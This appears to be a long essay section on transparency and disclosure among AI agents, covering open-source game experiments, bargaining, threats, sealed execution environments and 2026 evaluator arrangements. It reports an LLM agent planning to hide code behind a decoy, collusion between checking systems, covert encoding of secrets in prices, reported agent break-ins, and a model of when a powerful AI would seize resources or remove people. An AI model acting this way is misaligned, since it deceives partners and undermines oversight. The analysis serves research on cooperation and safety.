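Until recently, researchers wrote nearly all the programs in these games themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to write them. They first checked whether models could understand such programs. Their benchmark, SPARC, consists of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public software library named after Axelrod. A model reads the Python code of a strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't relying on informative names or comments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested them on versions with the comments removed and every name scrambled.

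| Model | Correct, original code | Correct, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

The models were less accurate on strategies that used randomness. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the best scores are a low estimate of what current systems could do.

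We can use Gauthier's condition to judge whether this accuracy would be enough. Suppose readers are right 88 per cent of the time about cooperators and exploiters alike, and their mistakes are independent. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability 0.88², or about 0.77, and an exploiter fools a conditional cooperator with probability 0.12. Conditional cooperators do better than exploiters once they make up more than about 18 per cent of the population. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody wrote the SPARC strategies to mislead a reader. The benchmark also tests only how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, whereas a partner needs to know how the strategy would treat the partner.

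In the main experiments, two agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other, then rewrote them nine times. Before each rewrite, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the record of play. Each program also received the text of its opponent's current program while running. The two games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and earn 1 for each coin they collect, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

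Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score. They told others to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception. They told a third group that it could mislead opponents where this helped. They ran each pairing ten times. All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents, but the other two kinds exploited them only moderately. Agents allowed to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

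A second language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' earlier programs. Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency. GPT-4o could also read each agent's private plan, but the agent's opponent could not, so feints may have been harder for the opponent to spot.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out that its opponent always followed a simple rule. It planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It told the programmer, which was the same model in a second step, to hide the simulation behind a decoy function that looked like a naive strategy, and never to mention simulation in the code. The finished program had no decoy, and anyone could read the simulation, although the function that scored its results had the bland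 name "score_after". The attempt was clumsy, but it shows that an agent that knows others will read its code may write the code to mislead them. A partner then needs to work out what the code does rather than trust how it looks.

The programs examined each other's code most in the first round, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to their opponents between rounds, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as independent of what the opponent had done. But the programs had little need to read code once they could rely on repeated play. This fits the theory, in which transparency matters most when agents meet only once. Transparency may therefore have contributed little to the cooperation in these games. All the games had visible code, so the scores can't show what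 the agents would have done without it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which kind of agent would spread if agents with higher scores became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. They suggest that cooperative agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to program. So visible code did not guarantee that cooperative agents would win.

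In a smaller experiment, they asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately and then played 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round in which both cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. So models can write programs that cooperate without being identical, whereas Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But the researchers' prompt also included a suggestion to cooperate at first and fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat, which could produce similar numbers without the programs comparing code.

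In all of these games, the rules made the code visible. The agents could use what they saw, and some could exploit it, but none had to decide whether to show its own code or insist on seeing its opponent's. Their ability to use visible code is much weaker evidence for the prediction than a choice to reveal their own would be. A more direct test would use a game that the agents play only once, so that tit for tat couldn't replace inspection. Each agent could publish its program for a small fee or keep it secret, and could refuse to play with an agent that kept its program secret. The researchers could vary the fee and the share of agents able to publish. If the theory of unravelling applies to language models, the agents that can publish should do so more often as the fee falls, and also as the share able to publish rises, because a silent agent is then less likely to be one that couldn't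 publish.

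## What disclosure costs the agent and others

A partner that can read an agent may use what it learns to decide whether to trust the agent, but also to pay it less, threaten it, find its weaknesses or copy its methods. The five-agent example represented all these drawbacks with a single number, 0.3, which was enough to stop unravelling halfway. In practice the drawbacks arise in different ways, and an agent can avoid some of them by disclosing less.

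### Bargaining with a partner that knows your limit

Suppose an agent sells computing time. It would accept any price above 40, and its partners would pay up to 100. While the agent is opaque, half of its partners are too suspicious to deal, and the others settle on a price of 70. The agent gains 30 on each deal it closes, or 15 on average for each partner it meets.

Now suppose that transparency would let it close nine deals in ten. If the price stayed at 70, it would average 27. But a partner that finds the number 40 in its code can offer 41. If *g* is the gain on each deal, transparency pays only if

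0.9*g* > 15.

So the gain has to stay above 16.7, and the price above 56.7. An agent that closed only one deal in ten while opaque would average 3, and would benefit from transparency if it kept more than 3.3 on each deal. The agents that others trust least can therefore tolerate the hardest bargaining and still benefit from transparency.

In some negotiations, language models already hide how much they would be willing to pay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied models acting as buyers whose valuation of the goods was private. High-valuation buyers imitated low-valuation ones in 13.8 per cent of their turns on average, apparently to avoid paying more, while low-valuation buyers imitated high-valuation ones in 1.3 per cent. Low-valuation buyers tried much more often to show that their valuation was low.

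Yet exposing a limit may do less harm to current models than theory predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. With all five models, the side whose limit was exposed got 58 to 70 per cent of the available gain, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. The exposed side opened with an ambitious price, and the informed side made concessions towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that models often worked out early what their partner cared about, but did not reliably use this to get a better exchange.

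This protection may not last. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to maximise profit, the models became stronger bargainers and less honest ones.

Exact information can also help both sides, by showing them which trades are worth making. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, compared exact disclosure with a rougher kind. In their trading game, two copies of a model exchanged goods after learning either how the other ranked the goods or exactly what it thought each was worth. In their auctions, three buyers and three sellers learned either the order of everyone's values and costs or the exact figures. The table gives the share of the maximum possible gain that the agents achieved together:

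| Game and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade, GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **Trade, GPT-5.1** | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| **Trade, GPT-6 Luna** | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| **Trade, Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| **Auction, Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Auction, Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the trading game, the two models that already did well with rankings had little left to learn from exact values and lost some of the gain, while the two that did badly had more to learn. Given exact values, several models made more counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain but shrank the total. In the auctions, sellers asked for more than buyers offered, so profitable trades fell through. An agent that discloses its exact values therefore risks losing the deal as well as getting a worse price.

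### Threats

Suppose a blackmailer can destroy something worth 10 to an agent, and would lose 1 by doing so. If the agent's code shows that the agent would pay anything less than 10 to prevent this, the blackmailer can demand 9.9. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) finds that an attacker who can destroy part of the deposit of someone who helps run the cryptocurrency Ethereum would likewise demand the most that the victim would pay, provided that carrying out the threat would be in the attacker's interest if the victim refused.

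A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening an agent whose code shows that it never pays. If the agent is opaque, the blackmailer has to guess whether it will pay. Suppose the blackmailer demands 9, thinks the agent will pay with probability *y*, and is committed to carrying out the threat after a refusal, at a loss of 1 to itself. The threat is then worth 9*y* − (1 − *y*) to the blackmailer, which is positive if *y* is above one tenth. An opaque agent that would never pay may therefore still receive threats and suffer the damage when it refuses, so it gains by making its code readable. An agent that gives in to threats has a reason to stay opaque, or to change itself before revealing its code.

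Disclosure can come too late to protect the agent. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies agents that can bind themselves irrevocably to a course of action. An agent can deter a threat by binding itself first, but not by binding itself last, because the others have already made their moves. If the blackmailer has already bound itself to carry out the threat, an agent that then reveals its refusal to pay loses the 10.

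Readable motives can also help those who make threats. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) considers traders who rate each other after a sale. If Bob shows Alice that he would answer a bad rating with one of his own, she does better to praise him even if he served her badly. The paper's remedy is to hold the ratings in escrow, which protects honest raters by keeping each trader unsure what the other will do.

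### Attackers and copiers

Someone who has an agent's full code can run private copies of it and try one attack after another. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker has little chance against an agent that stops dealing with them after the first attempt. With a private copy, the attacker can expect to find an attempt that works after about 10,000 tries, and then use only that one on the real agent.

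The code may also be worth stealing. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay once she has seen it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea, who waited about forty years for his full reward after showing officials his clock. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which many relationships with investors never formed, partly because founders feared imitation. An AI system's planning methods could be similarly valuable to a rival. Its developer may lose from disclosure too. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that inspecting firms' pricing algorithms can leak the intellectual property of whoever wrote them.

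### When only one side can read the other

An agent that discloses first may face a partner that stays opaque. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. But Bobble could have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she walks away and neither gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it would do with her money.

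The new game has an equilibrium in which Bobble cooperates 93 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would then always cheat. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If the simulation cost *c* thousand dollars, Bobble would cheat *c* per cent of the time and Alice would gain 25 − 1.25*c* thousand dollars, which falls to zero when *c* is 20. Another equilibrium remains in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away.

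Only one side needs to be open here because Alice has no way to cheat Bobble. In the running example, the reader can defect too, so one readable player isn't enough to make cooperation stable.

Where one player's gain is always the other's loss, disclosure can only help the reader. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 10, and the reader wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 otherwise. If neither can see the other's choice, the reader loses 0.8 on average. If the reader can simulate the other player for free, it wins 1 every time.

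In another of their examples, disclosure leaves both players worse off. Two people could start a business together and earn 100 each. One would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other would go to prison if he guessed wrong, so he wouldn't try. But if he can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business. Being readable exposes her to an untrustworthy partner, even though her own trustworthiness is not in doubt.

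Being read can also give an agent power over its reader. In another game, the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1 if neither can see the other's move. If the reader can see the other player's move without giving up any payoff, the other player can choose a different move, and the reader's best reply then gives the reader 1 and the other player 2. The reader is therefore worse off for being able to look. The other player gains by visibly committing to a move, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

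### The cost to outsiders

Agents that can trust each other may use that trust against somebody else. For example, two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the other, and their customers pay more as a result. A program that cooperates only when it has proof that the other will cooperate works as well for a price-fixing agreement as for an honest one.

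Duclaux and colleagues' work on partial transparency is concerned with collusion, which they define as coordination that serves the agents' own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement they work under. Developers may, for example, have AI systems check one another's work. If each system is tempted to report the other but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, then colluding is a form of mutual cooperation. In their simulations, programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. They therefore suggest that designers control how much AI systems can learn about one another.

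Evidence from markets is less clear. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), learning algorithms can reach prices above the competitive level without anyone programming them to, but researchers still dispute how large the threat is. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that many arguments about collusion assume that firms can decode each other's algorithms. It adds that two learning algorithms trying to predict each other might never settle on a stable outcome. It also warns that courts could treat excessive openness between competitors as evidence of an illegal agreement.

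Outsiders also gain from transparency if they can read the agents. An overseer might want AI systems to be readable to people but opaque to each other, which is nearly the opposite of what the systems would need to trade among themselves.

### Revealing goals, or only a rough version of them

Hall proposed that an AI reveal its utility function but keep its knowledge private. This would prevent others from copying its methods and hide any weaknesses that can't be inferred from its goals. But a partner that knows exactly how much the AI values each outcome, and what its alternatives are, can work out the lowest offer it would accept and the threats it would most want to avoid. The proposal therefore does little to protect the AI from hard bargaining or blackmail.

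An agent can hide more by making a rougher disclosure. In another part of their experiments, Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller negotiate a single price. The two learned either each other's exact limits or only whether some price would benefit both. The researchers scored each outcome from 0, for no agreement, to 1, for an equal division of the gain. With up to six messages, learning the exact limits lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. So a rough disclosure protects an agent from some partners but leads to a worse outcome with others.

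The researchers knew both limits, so they could truthfully announce that a deal was possible. Real parties would need a mediator or some other way to compare their limits without showing them to each other.

### A small transparent part

An agent could publish a short routine that makes one particular decision for it, and keep everything else about itself private. The routine might be DUPOC, or a contract that releases a payment when goods arrive. When the deal ends, or if the partner breaks it, the agent goes back to deciding in its usual way. The routine restricts the agent only where somebody else depends on the routine.

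An agent that hands control to a readable routine still reveals the terms it will accept, and a partner that finds a mistake in the routine beforehand can exploit it after the handover. Both sides also need routines that the other can read. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that commitments which require agents to reveal source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement them in incompatible ways.

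Agents could hide even the routine from each other by using an *arena*, a shared computer that runs a negotiating program from each side. The two programs read each other inside the arena, which publishes only their decision. Each side has a reason to send a program that is easy to analyse, but the sender itself doesn't have to be, so a person could also use an arena.

The verdict can reveal a lot about the other party's limit. Suppose the programs always settle halfway between the two limits. A seller with a limit of 40 who sees a price of 70 knows that the buyer's limit was 100. Even a verdict of only "deal" or "no deal" leaks information if a party can try again. A seller could send a series of negotiators with different false limits, halving the range of possible values for the buyer's limit each time. Ten attempts would narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1. The arena therefore has to restrict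 repeated attempts or make each verdict binding.

### Whether the hidden part can act around the visible one

A critic could reply that making only part of an agent transparent proves little, because a partner could understand that part perfectly and still lose. An agent might send a sincere negotiator that knows nothing of the agent's real plans, collect whatever concessions the negotiator wins, and later ignore the verdict.

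This objection fails if the transparent part alone controls the deal, as with a move that only DUPOC can sign. An arena that holds both the payment and the file the buyer wants can exchange them itself. The objection is much stronger when the agent has to do something afterwards, or when its opaque part supplies the facts the routine acts on.

A deposit covers some of the cases in between. Suppose the agent could gain *G* by getting around the agreement, and its partner would detect this with probability *s*. If the routine holds a deposit *D* and forfeits it on detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

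*D* > *G*/*s*.

If an agent would gain 1 by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 2 is enough to deter it. If it would gain 1,000 and has a 1% chance of being caught, the deposit has to exceed 100,000, which may be more than the deal is worth. The partner also has to estimate the gain (*G*) and the chance of detection (*s*) without seeing the part of the agent that would cheat. No deposit deters an agent that expects to become powerful enough to take it back.

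The partner needs evidence about the whole agent to trust a promise of that sort. The agent might be willing to provide this evidence if it could limit how the partner uses it.

### Disclosure on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war over some territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong Country 2 fights. Country 2 could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but they would also see which of two places is its weak point. Suppose Country 1 gains 1 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 2 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would gain 1. A strong Country 2 therefore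 keeps the inspectors out, and war follows.

In their model, each player has some private information and submits a device to act for it. The device reads the other players' devices, then decides whom to disclose the information to and what action to take. Country 2's device could disclose only if Country 1's device was committed to making an acceptable offer and leaving the weak point alone.

Their main theorem says which plans such devices can make stable. Suppose a player with private information *t* expects a payoff of *x*(*t*) from a plan. Let *s* be the other players' private information and *τ*(*s*) the way they would punish the player for submitting a different device. The plan is stable if, for every player, every *t* and every action *a* the player might take,

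*x*(*t*) ≥ E[*u*(*t*, *s*, *a*, *τ*(*s*))].

The right-hand side is the player's expected payoff under punishment. The expectation runs over *s* because the others share their information among themselves but hide it from the player they are punishing. Each device discloses and follows the plan if all the other devices match the agreed ones. If one differs, the rest withhold their information from its owner and carry out the punishment. The inequality ensures that the owner gains nothing by submitting a different device. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium satisfies this condition. The stable plans include efficient ones, meaning that no other plan could make one player better off without making another worse off.

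The seller of computing time could use this to protect its price. Its device would reveal its code only to partners whose devices were bound not to use the number 40 against it. But many unequal plans are also stable, as with Tennenholtz's theorem.

Devices that require an exact match are as fragile as the copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulating program so that it also decides when to disclose. The simulating program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *e*. A player who submits something else can gain at most (1 − *e*)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. At *e* = 0.01, that is about 2 per cent of that payoff.

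A partner that reads an agent's program may find private information in it before the agent has decided to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other inside a secure box and report only what each has agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

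### Examination in a sealed machine

Stephenson and colleagues work out a similar idea for selling inventions. The sale takes place inside a trusted execution environment:

1. The buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into the sealed environment, and the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the machine releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
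4. If either refuses, the machine deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent learned.

Unlike a human expert, a program can be built to forget an invention on request. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller shows nothing and gets 40, and the buyer gets 0. In the sealed environment, the two agents split the extra 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, provided that the agents serve their owners faithfully and the secret isn't worth more than the hardware can protect.

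They estimate that limit by asking when the companies that supply the hardware would gain by stealing the secret together. Suppose each company's breach has a 50% chance of being detected, and each company involved pays a penalty *C* if any breach is detected. A secret held by one company is safe up to a value of *C*. If three companies hold parts of it and all three would have to collude to steal it, the limit rises to 21*C*. A seller with a more valuable secret can reveal part of it. The calculation assumes that somebody can impose the penalty, which may not be possible with an AI system powerful enough to ignore courts.

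A seller might prefer to prove a few facts about the invention and show nothing else, but the buyer may not know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift. She receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds while using very little petrol, buys it, and finds that it is an elephant. She hadn't thought to ask how much water it drinks. A partner that asks an AI system to prove a list of separate properties could similarly miss an important one, whereas an examiner that sees the whole system can work out what to ask. A single fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

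An agent that wanted only to be trusted could change the third step so that the machine released a verdict and deleted the agent's code even after a successful deal. This comes closest to answering the objection about hidden parts, since the examiner could read the entire agent. But the examiner still has to understand what it reads, and the agent may have copies elsewhere. The examiner could also leak information through the output. A price between $0 and $100, stated to the cent, can take about 10,000 values, so the examiner could encode the four-letter password in the prices of two deals. To prevent this, the machine would have to calculate the price by a fixed rule or publish only a yes or no.

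AI agents also have to recognise when such a place is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judge model scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1:

| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No sealed environment | 0.303 |
| A statement that the environment was sealed | 0.445 |
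| The same statement, and a successful attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

The models revealed more after an unsupported statement, and a successful attestation added little on average. Its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 after a successful attestation, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation. The environment and the attestations were simulated, so the experiment tested only how the models responded to the evidence. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under the promise of a sealed environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally.

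## Who presses for transparency, and when the pressure ends

An AI system has a reason to be open only if somebody it needs would otherwise refuse to deal with it. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. By late 2026, governments, safety researchers and some developers were demanding more openness about AI systems, but nearly all of these demands fell on the companies that build the systems rather than on the systems themselves.

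### What buyers ask, and what developers tell them

An online shop that sells to AI agents, or the payment network behind it, can require each agent to identify itself. A registry might record which company runs the agent, and a signed message might show that its owner authorised a purchase. The shop then knows whom to charge or sue, and an agent that cheated it can't easily return under a new name. The shop still learns nothing about how the agent makes decisions, and an exploiter could register truthfully. Identification helps because it makes reputation and courts work again, so where it succeeds, buyers have less need to see an agent's code.

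Buyers don't seem to demand much evidence of safety either. The latest AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that developers share far more about their products' features than about their safety. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. Liarokapis (2026), in *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap*, adds that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and that 23 showed no evidence of independent testing. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries in the Index. By publication, 23 per cent had replied, and only four of the 30 entries had received substantive comments.

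If these buyers reasoned like Grossman's, they would assume the worst of agents without published results, and every developer with good results would publish them. Perhaps buyers don't hold silence against a developer, or perhaps many developers have no good results to publish. The figures fit both explanations, but the contrast with how developers disclose product features favours the first. A developer loses sales immediately if it doesn't describe what its agent can do, whereas a safety failure comes later and may harm somebody other than the buyer.

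### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Stronger demands came from outside the market. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, because problems like the one behind the Hugging Face attack arise much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hoped to become such an evaluator, so it stood to gain, but its argument is consistent with the limits of any single inspection.

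In October, Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or exchanges with lawyers. Anthropic also generally withholds the design of its models, because the evaluators may work for other companies too. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can black out passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

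In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records and saved versions of the model from that run |
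| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

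Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such provisions "meta-transparency" rights. They matter because readers can hold an omission against a company only if they know about it, which is Milgrom's condition for unravelling.

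Some of the inspectors also have, or could have had, business ties to the companies they inspect. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

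The American government has also added some pressure. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. On 3 December the signatories met officials and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Courts may go further. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

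Demand for transparency has led companies to accept inspections that could leak valuable secrets, but this is poor evidence that AI systems would make *themselves* transparent. The evaluators negotiated with companies, which chose the models and records to share. A model could not have refused inspection to protect its privacy or offered more to earn trust.

Inspection might still change the systems indirectly. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about how to subvert the company's controls. A developer whose models reason in ways that are hard to follow could expect a worse report, and might train its next models to reason more clearly. Over several generations, AI systems could become more transparent without choosing to. This would resemble Hall's competition among AI systems, except that developers would do the selecting and could stop whenever inspectors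 lost interest.

### Opening the design to everyone

Embedded evaluators show the public their conclusions but little of the evidence. Two older positions disagree about whether developers should go further.

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard wanted developers to publish the whole design. He observes that experts in any specialised society make decisions on other people's behalf and may serve themselves instead. The main protection, he says, is to let those people see what the experts are doing. Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so its designers represent all of humanity whether they like it or not, and the stakes would strongly tempt them to abuse that position.

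Hibbard also expected openness to make AI safer. He doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly as it evolved, because it must act in a physical world that nobody can fully predict. He thought the next best approach was to let as many people as possible search the design for flaws. Openness would help even if a proof were possible, because readers often find errors in published proofs.

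One danger is that malicious or incompetent people would use the published design too. Hibbard answered that democratic governments, pushed by an informed public, would build good systems first and use them to stop the bad ones. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose secrecy has arguably served humanity well. The elites who control those weapons gain little by using them, whereas a small group with a secret AI could use it to increase its power and prevent anyone else from building one. His answer depends on progress being slow enough for governments to react. It also assumes that people can examine a published design, which is less true of a neural network than of the software Hibbard wrote.

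Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices. He thinks openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals is plausibly good, but openness about source code and scientific ideas, and perhaps about what systems can do, could make a race between developers closer. For example, a developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety work and still finish first. If published code helps its rivals cut the lead to two months, it has to skip most of that work or lose the race.

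Bostrom therefore favours partial openness, which lets outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. The arrangements of 2026 are closer to this than to Hibbard's proposal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows some relevant information to evaluators instead of publishing it, because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Hibbard's worry still applies, since everyone else has to rely on a few inspectors invited by the developers.

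Bostrom also notes that laboratories hoping to hire talented researchers have a reason unrelated to safety to let them publish. Such researchers want to publish, partly to show future employers what they can do. The resulting openness about science is one of the kinds that Bostrom thinks could intensify a race.

### When an agent no longer needs its partners

The companies gave way because they need customers, staff and permission to operate. An AI system acting for itself would be under similar pressure only as long as it needed others more than they needed it, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. We can express this limit as an inequality. An agent gains by being transparent only if

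*V* > *C* + *T*.

Here *V* is the value of the deals an agent would gain by being transparent, *C* is what it would lose by disclosing, and *T* is what it could take from the same partners without their consent. *T* belongs on the right because an agent that deals honestly gives up the chance to take things by force or fraud.

As an agent grows more powerful, *V* probably rises at first, because the agent has more to offer and attracts more partners. Later *V* may fall, as the agent learns to make for itself what it used to buy. The weaker party may then earn too little to cover its upkeep, even if, as economists sometimes point out, two parties can gain from trade when one is better at everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate this with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal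 combustion engine had replaced many of them. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage wouldn't have covered their feed. A powerful AI might also remove people to make room for better trading partners.

*C* could rise or fall as an agent becomes more powerful. A powerful agent has less to fear from blackmailers and can rewrite itself more easily, but its methods are worth more to anyone who copies them.

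*T* is likely to change most. Suppose an agent's partners hold resources worth 100 to it. It could seize them with probability *w*, and would lose *L* if it tried and failed. Then

*T* = 100*w* − *L*(1 − *w*),

or zero if this is negative, since the agent doesn't have to try. Let the deals be worth 30 and disclosure cost 5, so that honest dealing brings in 25. If *L* is 50, *T* reaches 25 when *w* is one half. Below that the agent prefers to be open, and above it the agent prefers to attack. The threshold depends on how much the agent has to lose:

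| Loss if the attempt fails | Chance of success at which openness stops paying |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

Partners can prolong the pressure on an agent to be transparent by making failure worse for it, but this doesn't help once the agent is certain to succeed. For instance, they can keep the ability to shut it down.

*T* can be large even for an agent that couldn't win a fight. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI much cleverer than people could talk them into a series of trades that respected their property rights but left them with almost nothing. *T* has to include whatever the agent could get this way, so the pressure on a very persuasive AI to be transparent could end well before it had any physical power.

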